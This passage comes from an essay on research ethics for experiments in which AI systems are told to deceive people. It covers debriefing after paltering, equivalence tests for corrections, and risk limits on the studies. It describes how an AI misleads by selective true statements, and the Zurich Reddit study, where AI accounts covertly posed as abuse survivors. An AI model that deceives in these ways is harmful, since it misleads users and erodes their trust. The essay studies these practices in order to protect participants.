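> This study was about persuasion. We instructed the AI to mislead you, and some of the information it gave you may have been false.

The participant now has a reason to distrust the AI but doesn't know what to stop believing. They might guess that the AI invented the trial, which would be a new false belief. If they look the trial up, they will find that it exists and that the 70% figure is right, and they may then trust the AI's answer more than the debriefing.

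Distrust of the source helps somewhat. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) showed 292 people news articles containing a false claim. Readers relied on the claim less when they learned that the person who made it had a conflict of interest. Correcting the claim worked better, and doing both worked best. Because the claims were false, the experiment doesn't show how well either method works against misleading true statements.

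A sentence-by-sentence debriefing would check everything the AI wrote:

> Researchers tested Kelvatrine on people with frequent migraines. After three months, 70% of those who took it were having fewer attacks. None of them had a serious side effect. Doctors in 12 countries now prescribe it. All four statements are true.

This is probably worse than no debriefing. The participant still thinks that Kelvatrine prevents migraines, and the researchers have now vouched for all the evidence. An automated system that looks only for false claims would make the same mistake, because it would find nothing to correct.

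An inference-based debriefing starts with the false conclusion. It then supplies the omitted facts and explains how the AI's selection misled the reader:

> The AI's answer may have led you to think that Kelvatrine prevents migraines. The trial gives no good reason to think so. Of the people who took a dummy pill, 69% also had fewer attacks. Migraines come and go, and people often join trials when theirs are unusually bad, so many improve whatever they take. Doctors in 12 countries do prescribe Kelvatrine, but for high blood pressure. Each statement the AI made was true. We instructed it to mislead you, and it did so by describing only one of the trial's two groups and by not saying what doctors prescribe the drug for.

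This corrects the main conclusion and gives the participant another explanation for the 70%. It also confirms that the AI's statements were true, so the participant has no reason to reject them. But it doesn't correct the false impression left by "None of them had a serious side effect." That statement suggests that the drug is safe, which a trial with 200 people taking it can't establish. If one person in 100 had a serious reaction, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none among 200. The debriefing needs another sentence saying that the trial was too small to rule out uncommon side effects.

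Omissions like this are easy to overlook because nothing in the transcript marks them. An AI that writes a correction from the transcript would need information about the dummy pills from another source. Researchers could help by having the persuading model record, before each message, the conclusion the message is meant to produce and the facts it leaves out. This extends the idea of having the model list what it invents, though it would not catch unintended conclusions.

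The evidence for the three parts of this debriefing is uneven. The crash story supports addressing the conclusion directly. The burglary headlines support supplying the missing facts, as does a meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy, described by PsyPost (2018), in which coherent alternative explanations corrected misinformation better than ratings of the accuracy of specific statements. Still, naming another culprit did not eliminate the difference between implied and stated guilt in Rich and Zaragoza's second experiment. The main reason to explain how the selection misled people is that they deserve to know. None of these experiments tested the three parts together on AI text.

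### Asking before correcting

Some participants will have read the answer about Kelvatrine without concluding that it works. A debriefing that begins "you may have thought that Kelvatrine prevents migraines" could give them the idea. In slides from 2014, Ecker advised communicators not to repeat myths unnecessarily, because someone who reads that a vaccine's worst side effect is a sore arm may later remember only that it has side effects. Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce this backfire effect, but most of them concerned explicitly stated claims. With paltering, participants may first see the false conclusion stated in the debriefing.

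An experiment in Connor Desai's thesis gives some reason to take this seriously. One group read about the false cause of an event only in the correction, and some of their later answers still referred to it. They didn't necessarily believe it, since people may mention a cause simply because they have just read about it.

Researchers can reduce the risk by first asking an open question, such as "What, if anything, did you conclude about Kelvatrine?" Participants who answer that the drug prevents migraines then receive the full inference-based debriefing. Those who report no such conclusion receive the omitted facts in neutral terms, for instance that 69% of people taking a dummy pill also improved. This protects them if they draw the false conclusion later, without suggesting it now. The question can also reveal conclusions the researchers didn't expect, such as that the drug is safe for children.

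Asking participants what they concluded has its own drawbacks. Some will form a conclusion only because someone asked for one, and others won't mention one they hold. Asking for reasons as well could make the belief harder to remove, since Anderson and colleagues' students held on to their theories about firefighters more after writing an explanation. It therefore seems better to ask participants what they concluded but not why, at least until they have read the correction.

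When a false conclusion could lead to harm, failing to correct it is a greater risk than introducing it to people who hadn't drawn it. Someone who stops taking a proven migraine medicine because Kelvatrine sounds better could be much worse off, whereas someone who first hears the false conclusion in the debriefing also hears why it is wrong. For a real medicine, researchers should probably ask the open question first, to find out what else they need to correct, and then tell every participant what the false conclusion is and why it is wrong.

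## How can a study show that its correction worked?

To show that a correction worked, researchers need to compare people who saw only the false content, people who saw it and then a debriefing, and people who saw neither. The differences between these groups' average beliefs give three quantities:

- The exposure effect, T, is the average belief of people who saw the false content without a debriefing, minus the average belief of the never-exposed control.
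- The residual effect, R, is the same difference for people who also read a debriefing.
- The share undone is 1 − R/T.

In the vaccine experiment by Clayton and colleagues, T was 14.3 percentage points and R was 8.4, so the share undone was 1 − 8.4/14.3, or about 41%. That figure is very uncertain, because the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −12% to 78%. A negative share would mean that the debriefing made matters worse.

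The share is even less stable when T is small. Suppose the true values are 2 points for T and 1 for R, so that the debriefing undoes half of the effect. If chance lowers the estimate of T to 0.5 while the estimate of R stays at 1, the share becomes −100%. If the estimate of T falls to −0.5, the share becomes 300%. Researchers should report the share only when T is clearly above zero, so it should not be reported for the election experiment by Clayton and colleagues.

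A debriefing can undo most of an effect and still leave a lot of false belief. A debriefing that cuts an effect from 40 points to 8 has undone 80% of it, while one that cuts an effect from 4 points to 2 has undone only 50% but leaves people less misled. For participants, the residual effect (R) matters more than the share undone. Researchers still need the original effect (T), because a residual effect of zero doesn't show that the correction worked if the false content never persuaded anyone.

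### What each design can show

| Design | Example | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third rating, after the debriefing | Costello and colleagues | How far each person's belief moved | T or R, unless there is also a never-exposed control |
| Belief question placed at random before or after the debriefing | Clayton and colleagues | T and R within one session | Whether the correction lasts, or which individuals changed their minds |
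| False content crossed with type of debriefing | Greenspan and Loftus, second study | T, and R for each debriefing, about a week later | How much each debriefing achieved at first |
| Different false items at each session | Greene and Murphy | Whether people believe corrected items less than new ones | T, or how much general wariness contributed |
| Delayed follow-up, added to another design | Greene and Murphy | Whether effects remain after a delay | What happened to people who didn't return |

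A third belief rating, taken after the debriefing, is the easiest of these checks to add, but researchers still leave it out. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and in some conditions the chatbot steered them towards a hidden goal. Participants rated a related belief before and after the chat, but not after the full debriefing that followed. One more slider would have taken a few seconds and shown whether belief fell after the debriefing, though not what caused any fall.

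For a study with a single session, the best default is probably to randomise whether each participant answers the belief question before or after the debriefing. Everyone still receives the debriefing before leaving, and each person can answer the question just once, so nobody has an earlier answer to stay consistent with. This design needs a group that never sees the deceptive text and a survey program that can randomise page order.

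Crossing the false content with the debriefing also lets a study check whether the debriefing itself makes people believe the false claim. Some people read the debriefing without ever seeing the false content, and if their belief in the claim rises, the debriefing caused the rise. This check would be especially useful after paltering.

Comparing corrected stories with new ones at follow-up avoids sending anyone home with an uncorrected false story, but the new stories are not quite a never-exposed control. Participants rate them just after reading them, so the ratings include any persuasive effect of a first reading. Equal ratings for corrected and new stories could therefore mean that the debriefing did nothing.

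### Leaving some people uncorrected for a while

To measure the exposure effect a week later, researchers have to let some people go a week without a correction. Greenspan and Loftus did this in their second study and fully debriefed participants at the end of the follow-up session. But 81 of the 529 students who completed the first session did not complete the follow-up. If they dropped out evenly across the six groups, 13 or 14 of them had seen the false details and missed both debriefings.

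This hardly matters for a false belief that a thief in a film stole a camera, but it would matter a great deal for a false belief that people can safely stop taking their blood-pressure tablets.

Greene and Murphy suggest that future studies could delay the debriefing for a control group. Researchers who do this should send the correction on a fixed date to everyone in the group, whether or not they take the follow-up survey. They can also keep the group small. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 85 people per group give a 90% chance of detecting an exposure effect of 10 points. Showing that a residual effect is close to zero takes far more people, but those people all receive the debriefing immediately.

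Delaying the correction carries some risk, however carefully researchers plan it. Participants may act on the false belief during the delay or repeat it to someone the researchers can't reach, and they may never open the message that corrects it. A delay is therefore defensible only for claims that people are unlikely to act on. For riskier claims, researchers can measure T in the few minutes before the debriefing, but they won't learn how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted.

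### Why a non-significant residual is not proof

Researchers often conclude that a debriefing worked when they find no statistically significant difference between debriefed and never-exposed people. But a study can also get this result because it has too few participants. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Even if differences of up to 3 beats per minute are considered too small to matter, the data can't rule out a larger one.

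Researchers often conclude that there is no effect because a result is non-significant. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result. In debriefing research, this mistake also gives researchers an incentive to run smaller studies, which are more likely to find no significant residual effect of the deception.

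After the enhanced debriefing tested by Greenspan and Loftus, the misleading questions had no significant effect on what students said the thief had stolen (p = 0.60). But the comparison involved only 148 students, about 11% of whom chose the camera, which was the false answer. These figures imply a 90% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −6 to 11 percentage points, so the misleading questions could still have been causing about one exposed student in ten to answer falsely.

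An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researchers. They first choose a margin, Δ, which is the largest residual effect they would accept. They then test whether the data are inconsistent with a residual of Δ or more, and with one of −Δ or less. If SE is the standard error of R, the two test statistics are:

> t(upper) = (R − Δ) / SE
>
> t(lower) = (R + Δ) / SE

In a large sample, with a 5% error rate for each test, the debriefing passes if t(upper) is below −1.645 and t(lower) is above 1.645. This is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval for R lying between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the tests each have a 5% chance of error, on opposite sides.

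A residual can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. If R is 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.3, it is clearly above zero, but its 90% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.3, well inside a margin of 2. A small study may establish neither a difference nor equivalence. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* explains that tests of difference and equivalence evaluate different hypotheses, so any combination of results is possible.

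Costello and colleagues treated their confidence intervals as equivalence bounds. In their first experiment, the AI's success at promoting conspiracy theories differed from its success at arguing against them by 1.5 points (95% interval, −0.95 to 4.01), so they could rule out a difference of more than about 4 points in either direction. This is informative, but readers must still decide whether 4 points matters. Choosing a margin in advance would set a standard that the study could fail to meet.

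### How many people does it take?

For two groups of equal size, and assuming that the true residual effect is zero, Lakens gives this formula for the number of people needed in each group:

> n = 2 × (z(α) + z(β/2))² / (Δ/SD)²

Here α is the error rate for each one-sided test, β is the chance of missing true equivalence, and each z is the matching cut-off on the normal curve. Suppose researchers choose a margin of 2 points on a 100-point scale and expect a standard deviation of 20, so Δ/SD is 0.1. With α at 0.05, z(α) is 1.645. For 90% power, β is 0.10 and β/2 is 0.05, so z(β/2) is also 1.645. The study therefore needs 2 × 3.29² / 0.1², or about 2,165 people per group.

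That is 4,330 people, not counting an undebriefed group. Even with that many people, the 90% interval extends 1 point on either side of the estimate, so the debriefing passes only if the observed residual is between −1 and 1.

The required number of people depends heavily on the assumptions. If the debriefing leaves a residual of 1 point, which is within the margin, a study with 2,165 people per group would show that the residual is within the margin only half the time, and 90% power would take about 6,850 per group. In the advice experiment by Smith and colleagues, baseline ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points, but changes in belief had standard deviations of 22.6 and 25.0 in the two groups. A standard deviation of 25 would raise the original 2,165 to about 3,380. Adjusting for baseline ratings would lower the original number to about 1,620 if they correlate at 0.5 with final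 ratings.

A wider margin of 4 points would need only 542 people per group. Lakens suggests that when researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, they can use the smallest effect their sample lets them test. With 100 people per group and 80% power, that would be 0.414 standard deviations, or about 8 points here. This is a poor rule for debriefing because it would allow the smallest studies to leave participants with the most false belief, though it may be sensible for testing a psychological theory.

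Tomek and colleagues say that researchers should state and justify the margin, and that it should depend partly on the consequences of acting on the result. For a debriefing, researchers would need to consider what participants might do if they kept some of the false belief. A margin of 2 points seems strict for a claim about microwave ovens, but it might be too generous for the claim about blood-pressure tablets, because even if the average remaining effect is small, a participant could stop taking them.

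If a claim is clearly false, researchers need to test only whether R is below the upper margin, because nobody is worse off for believing the claim less than the never-exposed control group does. Under the same assumptions, this takes 1,713 people per group. If the claim is disputed, researchers need both tests, because a debriefing can also leave people too dismissive of it.

Few teams can recruit thousands of people just to test a debriefing. Lakens notes that margins as narrow as 0.1 standard deviations usually require a meta-analysis. Teams could use the same debriefing format and belief scale, then pool their results. A team running a small study could then use a debriefing that has already passed and check its own data for large failures.

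### What can make a correction look better than it is

One threat is a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that demand effects are not a meaningful problem in online experiments. They also point out that their AI's arguments for conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs but not what they were willing to share, although demand should have affected both. These arguments are reasonable for ratings taken straight after the chat, when participants have to guess what the researchers want, but weaker for ratings taken after a debriefing, when they no longer have to guess.

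Several precautions help a little. Shen and colleagues began with unrelated questions and later asked participants to explain in their own words what had influenced them. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* used different questions before and after a correction, because repeating a statement can reveal what a study is testing. Participants first rated a mock social media post and later rated three statements, including the claim that vaccines reduce sperm quality. However, a change in the score may then come from the change in questions. A never-exposed control group avoids this problem, because R depends only on how the groups answer the same final questions.

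Real choices are harder to fake than self-reports. Salvi and colleagues let people choose between a book and cash before and after a debriefing, and had to set the cash amount carefully. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when offered two dollars, which would have left few choices for the debriefing to change. In Dana's study, participants could choose between two small vouchers, one for microwave meals.

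Researchers could also send the follow-up survey under another name, so that participants don't connect it with the study. This would reduce demand effects, but it would deceive people about who is asking and would need its own debriefing.

Inattention is a particular danger in equivalence tests. People who click at random give the same answers whether or not they saw the false content, which pulls R towards zero. If a fifth of participants do this, a true residual of 2.5 points shrinks to 2. Random clicking also shrinks T, which is another reason to measure T. Clayton and colleagues used two attention checks and excluded those who failed, which kept the comparison fair because it happened before anyone saw misinformation. Excluding people who skimmed the debriefing would bias the comparison, since they saw the false content and may be the most likely to still believe it.

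Dropout can have a similar effect. Suppose 15% of the debriefed group don't return for a follow-up. If those who return have no residual and those who don't have a residual of 20 points, the group's true average is 3 points, but the study will measure zero. Costello and colleagues checked that similar proportions of people dropped out of both conditions, which is useful but does not show that the same kinds of people left. Researchers can also ask for contact details before the debriefing, when participants have no reason yet to feel cheated, and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people.

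Finally, researchers need ratings of true claims to detect whether a debriefing has made people suspicious of everything. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) collected such ratings when testing a briefing on misinformation. The full briefing raised the chance that a participant would rank a true claim above a false one from 76% to 80%, and belief in true claims did not fall. For unfamiliar claims, however, the estimated change in belief was imprecise, ranging from a fall of 0.12 points to a rise of 0.45 on a seven-point scale.

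Researchers should report average belief in true claims and in false claims separately, and set a margin for how far belief in true claims may fall. The gap between the two averages does not by itself show that a correction worked, because it can widen even when people believe true claims less. For example, if belief in true claims falls from 5.5 to 5.0 and belief in false ones from 3.5 to 2.5, the gap widens from 2.0 to 2.5.

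### When the average is back at baseline

Suppose 100 people each start by rating a claim 30. After a misleading chat and a debriefing, 80 of them rate it 20 and the other 20 rate it 70. A fifth of the participants leave 40 points more convinced than they arrived, but the average is 30 again because the correction persuaded the other four fifths, who leave 10 points less convinced. Judged by the average alone, the debriefing would seem to have restored everyone's original belief.

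An equivalence test on averages can miss a small group of people who still believe the claim. If average belief is 2 points higher in the debriefed group than in the never-exposed group, everyone could believe the claim 2 points more, or 5% of people could believe it 40 points more. Researchers should therefore also compare the share of people in each group who score above some threshold, such as 50. With 2,165 people in each group and about 10% above the threshold, they could estimate the difference to within roughly 1.5 percentage points.

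The never-exposed group is necessary because some people would have believed the claim anyway, and others give erratic answers. After the enhanced debriefing tested by Greenspan and Loftus, 18% of the students who had first chosen the camera chose it again. But 10% of those who had read the same misleading questions and not chosen it at first also chose it the second time, presumably because they guessed or forgot. So a false answer after a debriefing does not always mean that the debriefing failed.

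This makes it hard to say which individuals the study misled, but researchers can help them without knowing. If 12% of the debriefed group and 9% of the never-exposed group rate a false claim above 50, only about 3% of the debriefed group may believe it because of the study. Offering all 12% another correction would still do little harm.

### A protocol

Dana's researchers could have tested their correction as follows.

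1. Before recruiting anyone, they set the margins and justify them to their ethics board. Belief that microwaved food stays radioactive may be at most 2 points higher than in the never-exposed control, and belief in the true warning about metal at most 2 points lower.

2. They randomly assign most participants to a debriefed group or a never-exposed control. A third, smaller group chats with the AI and rates the claim just before its debriefing, to measure T. The control group also reads the false claim in order to rate it, so its members receive the correct answer after their last survey.

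3. They check each debriefed person's final rating. Anyone who rates the claim above 50, or at least 10 points above their own baseline, goes on to a second correction. Dana, who went from 30 to 40, would qualify.

4. The second correction starts by asking what still makes the claim seem plausible, and then addresses the answer. Dana might mention the Swiss laboratory. Letting participants question the researchers, as Sen and Lee did, is a good addition, but people who don't realise they are mistaken have little reason to ask. Participants rate the claim once more, and those who remain unconvinced can say so and still receive their payment. Some ratings will fall simply because unusually high answers tend to be followed by lower ones, so the researchers judge the whole procedure by comparing everyone in the debriefed group, including those who never needed a second correction, with the control.

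5. A month later, both main groups rate the claims again. If the researchers expect 30% of people not to return, they need to start with about 3,100 per group to finish with 2,165. If the residual is now outside the margin, they send everyone who saw the false content another correction.

6. Someone outside the research team looks at the results after the first 200 people in each main group. With a standard deviation of 20, the 90% interval for R extends about 3.3 points on either side at that stage. The study stops if the whole interval is above the 2-point margin, which would happen if R were greater than about 5.3. It also stops if a participant reports serious harm. Repeating this check after every further 200 people makes a false alarm more likely, but a false alarm costs only a pause, whereas missing a real failure would mean misleading more people. If the study stops, the researchers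 tell the ethics board, send a better correction to everyone who has already taken part, and test the new debriefing on new participants.

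## Which deceptive AI behaviours can be tested on people?

If their first debriefing fails, Dana's researchers might take a month to notice the problem and send a better correction, but a false belief about microwave ovens does little damage in that time. Other deceptions can quickly cause harm that no debriefing can undo. For example, someone whom an AI persuades to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets may have a stroke before the follow-up survey.

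### Sorting behaviours by risk

Whether researchers can test a deceptive behaviour on people depends partly on how bad the harm would be if the correction failed, and whether anyone could reverse it. It also depends on how long the deception has to last, and whether the person could act on the false belief, or tell someone else, before the researchers correct it.

| Behaviour | Worst likely harm | Reversible? | Length of deception | Acting or telling others first |
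|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivia question | Embarrassment | Yes, by giving the right answer | Minutes | Possible, but rarely matters |
| False health claim | Anything from needless worry to death | The belief often is, but an injury may not be | Minutes | Likely if the debriefing comes late |
| Covert political persuasion | A vote the person would not otherwise have cast | Not after the vote | Weeks | Likely |
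| Long companionship with hidden aims | Dependence, or humiliation on learning the truth | Only partly | Weeks or months | Very likely |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Death | No | One message could be enough | Possible at any moment |

The last question often matters most, because a debriefing can change what participants believe but can't undo what they have done or reach people outside the study. If 1,000 participants hear a false claim and 2% of them each repeat it to a friend before the debriefing, 20 people will have heard it from someone they trust, and the researchers won't know who they are.

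Wrong trivia answers are the easiest deceptive behaviour to test on people. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses from an AI. Half the responses were false for the group whose AI never declined to answer. The researchers avoided polarising subjects such as politics and religion, and wrote every response in advance, so they knew exactly what each person had read. Participants saw a debriefing document at the end of the session, which typically lasted 17 minutes. Some questions were about health, law and finance, so a review board would still need to read them.

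When a study uses false health claims, the review board has to consider what participants might do if they believed them. The chats about knuckles and blood-pressure tablets both take eight minutes, but only the one about tablets fails on severity and reversibility, because acting on it could cause serious, permanent harm.

Encouraging self-harm is too dangerous to test on people, even with screening, a short session and a good debriefing. If 20 of 1,000 volunteers were at risk of harming themselves and a screening questionnaire identified 18 of them, the other two would still talk to an AI that told them to harm themselves.

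### What researchers already leave out

Shen and colleagues set similar limits for their study of chatbots with hidden goals. The harmful goals included getting people to rely more on AI or give up personal data. The researchers ruled out self-harm, illegal activity, explicit threats and severe coercion. They treated the study as involving authorised deception, and an ethics board approved it. They revealed the hidden goal at the end.

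The remaining material still carried some risk. Participants could choose the question "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to," and the chatbot could promote the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. A participant could act on that belief the same evening, so the debriefing had to come at the end of the session, as it did.

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI that promotes a conspiracy theory also changes what people say in public. They decided it would be unethical to have participants publish such content, so they asked them to write an imaginary social media post and rate how likely they would be to share it. A real post could have misled readers who had not agreed to take part and would not be debriefed.

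Most research on misinformation stays much further from the limits. In *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023) reviewed 555 papers from 2016 to 2022, containing 759 studies that showed people false information. Among the studies that used text, 63% presented only one or two sentences. Fewer than 7% of all the studies included a delay before measuring the result, and only two reported a delay of a month or more. Belief was an outcome in 78% of the studies. Under 2% measured actual behaviour, nearly always online, and the one study of offline behaviour measured how fast people tapped keys.

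Murphy and colleagues suggest that ethical concerns may explain the lack of delays before measurement. Convenience probably contributes too, since showing a one-sentence headline and collecting an immediate rating is the cheapest way to run a study. The review can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how much more researchers would test if ethics boards let them.

### AI commenters on Reddit

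A team at the University of Zurich went well past these limits. To test how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory, they chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. The team measured success by counting "deltas", which users award to commenters who change or seriously challenge their view.

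Nobody on the forum knew that the comments were written by AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said that revealing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

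The Washington Post (2025) reports that the faculty's ethics committee reviewed the wider project in 2024, and that the Reddit experiment was one of its four studies. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But its advice was "not legally binding", and the researchers went ahead without telling participants anything or following the forum's rules. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that they also began tailoring replies to individual users without seeking new approval.

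The forum's users had asked for arguments against their own views, which is the researchers' best defence, but they expected those arguments to come from people. When someone writes that they survived a rape and draws a conclusion from it, the experience is part of the evidence. The AI on the forum invented such an experience, so it was inventing evidence, as the AI in Dana's study did with its Swiss laboratory. It did this in front of people who might have survived a rape themselves.

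The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the project's insights were important and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

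The university may have been right that few readers suffered lasting distress, though nobody seems to have measured it. But its assessment leaves out the harm to the forum. As the research director of a Cornell University laboratory pointed out, people may stop trusting that the other commenters are human, and the forum can't work without that trust. This harm is hard to fix with a debriefing, because learning the truth is what makes people suspicious.

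A proper debriefing was probably impossible, because the researchers could have messaged everyone who replied to an AI comment but not everyone who read one. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. That protects later readers, but someone who remembers the counsellor's story from February won't learn from its removal that an AI wrote it.

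The researchers apologised and permanently stopped using the data. Thousands of people may have read invented testimony for a study that the team decided not to formally publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly in future.

OpenAI used the same forum less intrusively. It tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, Retraction Watch notes, so the models never posted to unsuspecting users. AI companies also test persuasion with human participants. Shen and colleagues cite a test Anthropic published in 2024, which found that its models were nearly as persuasive as humans on emerging policy topics. It is hard to judge how much outside review these tests get, because the Common Rule may not cover them.

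### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Participants in the other study near the limits gave consent, though not to everything. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), American voters used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For one group of 1,422, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to argue in only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

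The covert campaign moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the campaign shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the conversation shifted them by about 21.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it do so. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

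Participants had agreed to a study that might expose them to "persuasive information", but they did not know that the assistant helping them plan their holidays would try to persuade them, or that it would argue against their views on basic income. The chatbot misled them about itself, but it did not clearly give them a false belief about the world, because the merits of basic income are a matter of opinion.

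Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study by Velez and colleagues exempt, but the ethics section does not identify the exemption. The one for benign behavioural interventions looks like a poor fit, because it requires the intervention to be brief and this one lasted eight weeks. The Common Rule may not have applied, because a philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, funded the study. The ethics section describes consent and a system that alerted the team to unsafe conversations, but no debriefing.

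A debriefing would have been unusually easy to write. The chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of only 1.2 conversations per person in the covert group, and the researchers had the transcripts. They could have shown each participant the relevant passages, disclosed the instruction behind them and added the best arguments on the other side. The 632 people assigned to the open conversation arguably needed a debriefing most, since it moved opinions ten times as far as the covert conversations did. The final survey ended about a month before the midterm elections. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have shown whether either effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

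An earlier pilot with the same participants came closer to deceptive AI text. For nine days in July, the chatbot had one of two instructions for conversations about social media. One was to give a balanced account of its effects on mental health. The other was to mislead by selection. The chatbot had to argue that the effects are good, cite supporting evidence and not volunteer any harms. It also had to drop the argument at once if the user showed signs of distress.

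The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by nine weeks it was no longer detectable. People in the one-sided group were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. This gap lasted about eight weeks, easily long enough for a parent to change a rule about a child's phone. The pilot was not preregistered, but it suggests that a mild covert campaign can leave false impressions for weeks if nobody corrects them.

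### A month with a companion

Experiments on long companionship are harder to debrief than those on political persuasion, because there may be no claim to correct. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with "Day", a companion chatbot with a hidden goal for each conversation. Some goals led Day to press for more detail about the person's feelings, and others led it to change the subject abruptly. The researchers then interviewed the participants and gradually showed them Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them.

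Some participants found this empowering, while others felt disenchanted. Miketta and Friese saw something similar on a smaller scale in their ostracism experiments, where people who learned that a computer program had ignored them still felt bad. Learning the truth about a companion can itself hurt, because it changes what the previous month meant. Interviews are a sensible way to handle that with 22 people, but they would be very expensive with 1,000.

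Day's aims were mild, but a companion that tried to make lonely people depend on it could lead them to neglect their friends, and a debriefing would not restore those friendships. Ending the study would also take the companion away, which could hurt even someone who had known about its aims from the start. A short conversation that nudges people towards dependence, like those in the hidden-goal study, is probably the most that researchers can responsibly test.

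### Do people meet this every day anyway?

People who defend these experiments often argue that participants already encounter misleading content, so one more exposure adds little risk. Greene and colleagues make a version of this argument, and the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk lends itself to it because it compares a study with daily life. Velez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Dana could have encountered those claims even if an ethics board had turned down her study.

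The reply is that researchers are responsible for the harm they cause, however common that harm is. A restaurant that gives a customer food poisoning is still at fault even if many other restaurants do the same.

Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. How common the content is affects how much risk a study adds, but not who is responsible for that risk. If a participant in the blood-pressure study has a stroke, the researchers are no less responsible because she might have read the same advice on a website.

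Researchers can also test the claim that a study adds little risk, and the eight-week experiment is evidence against it for the most common design. A chatbot that slipped arguments into ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect of one conversation of the kind researchers pay people to have. A typical persuasion experiment may therefore be much more persuasive than what participants encounter elsewhere, because researchers choose the topic, ensure the conversation happens and tell the model to argue as well as it can.

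Researchers have an advantage over the rest of the internet because they can correct what they have told people. Grok's users, for example, were not debriefed. A study can therefore add a strong exposure to deceptive text and still leave people no worse off, provided that its correction works and reaches them in time. The everyday argument is strongest when a study presents a familiar claim in a single session and uses a tested correction. It offers very little support to the Reddit experiment, whose readers had no choice about taking part and received no reliable correction.

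### Substitutes for deceiving people

Researchers have four main alternatives when a behaviour is too risky to test on people. They can tell participants about the deception in advance, use invented facts, simulate the participants, or study conversations that have already happened.

Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI persuaded people despite the notice in the consent form. Every group received the notice, so it may have reduced the effect, but it didn't eliminate it. Spearing and colleagues found that a general warning about AI tools did little by itself, whereas in Smith and colleagues' study, warnings about particular messages prevented most of the rise in belief.

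A general warning may protect the study's results better than it protects the participants. If the warning is specific enough to protect them, the study instead measures how well people resist a manipulation they have been warned about.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may make them more receptive. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing political arguments when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them. Disclosure, which the Zurich team assumed would ruin its study, would have changed the results, but not necessarily by making the AI less persuasive.

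**Invented facts.** A false claim about an imaginary drug such as Kelvatrine is much safer than one about a real medicine, because nobody can take the drug. Researchers can also withdraw every claim at once by telling participants that it doesn't exist. But participants have little to weigh against what the AI tells them, since they haven't read about the drug or heard of it from a doctor. They also have no symptoms that depend on the answer. Researchers can therefore use an invented drug to study how an AI misleads people about a trial, but not how it would persuade a frightened patient to give up a treatment that is working.

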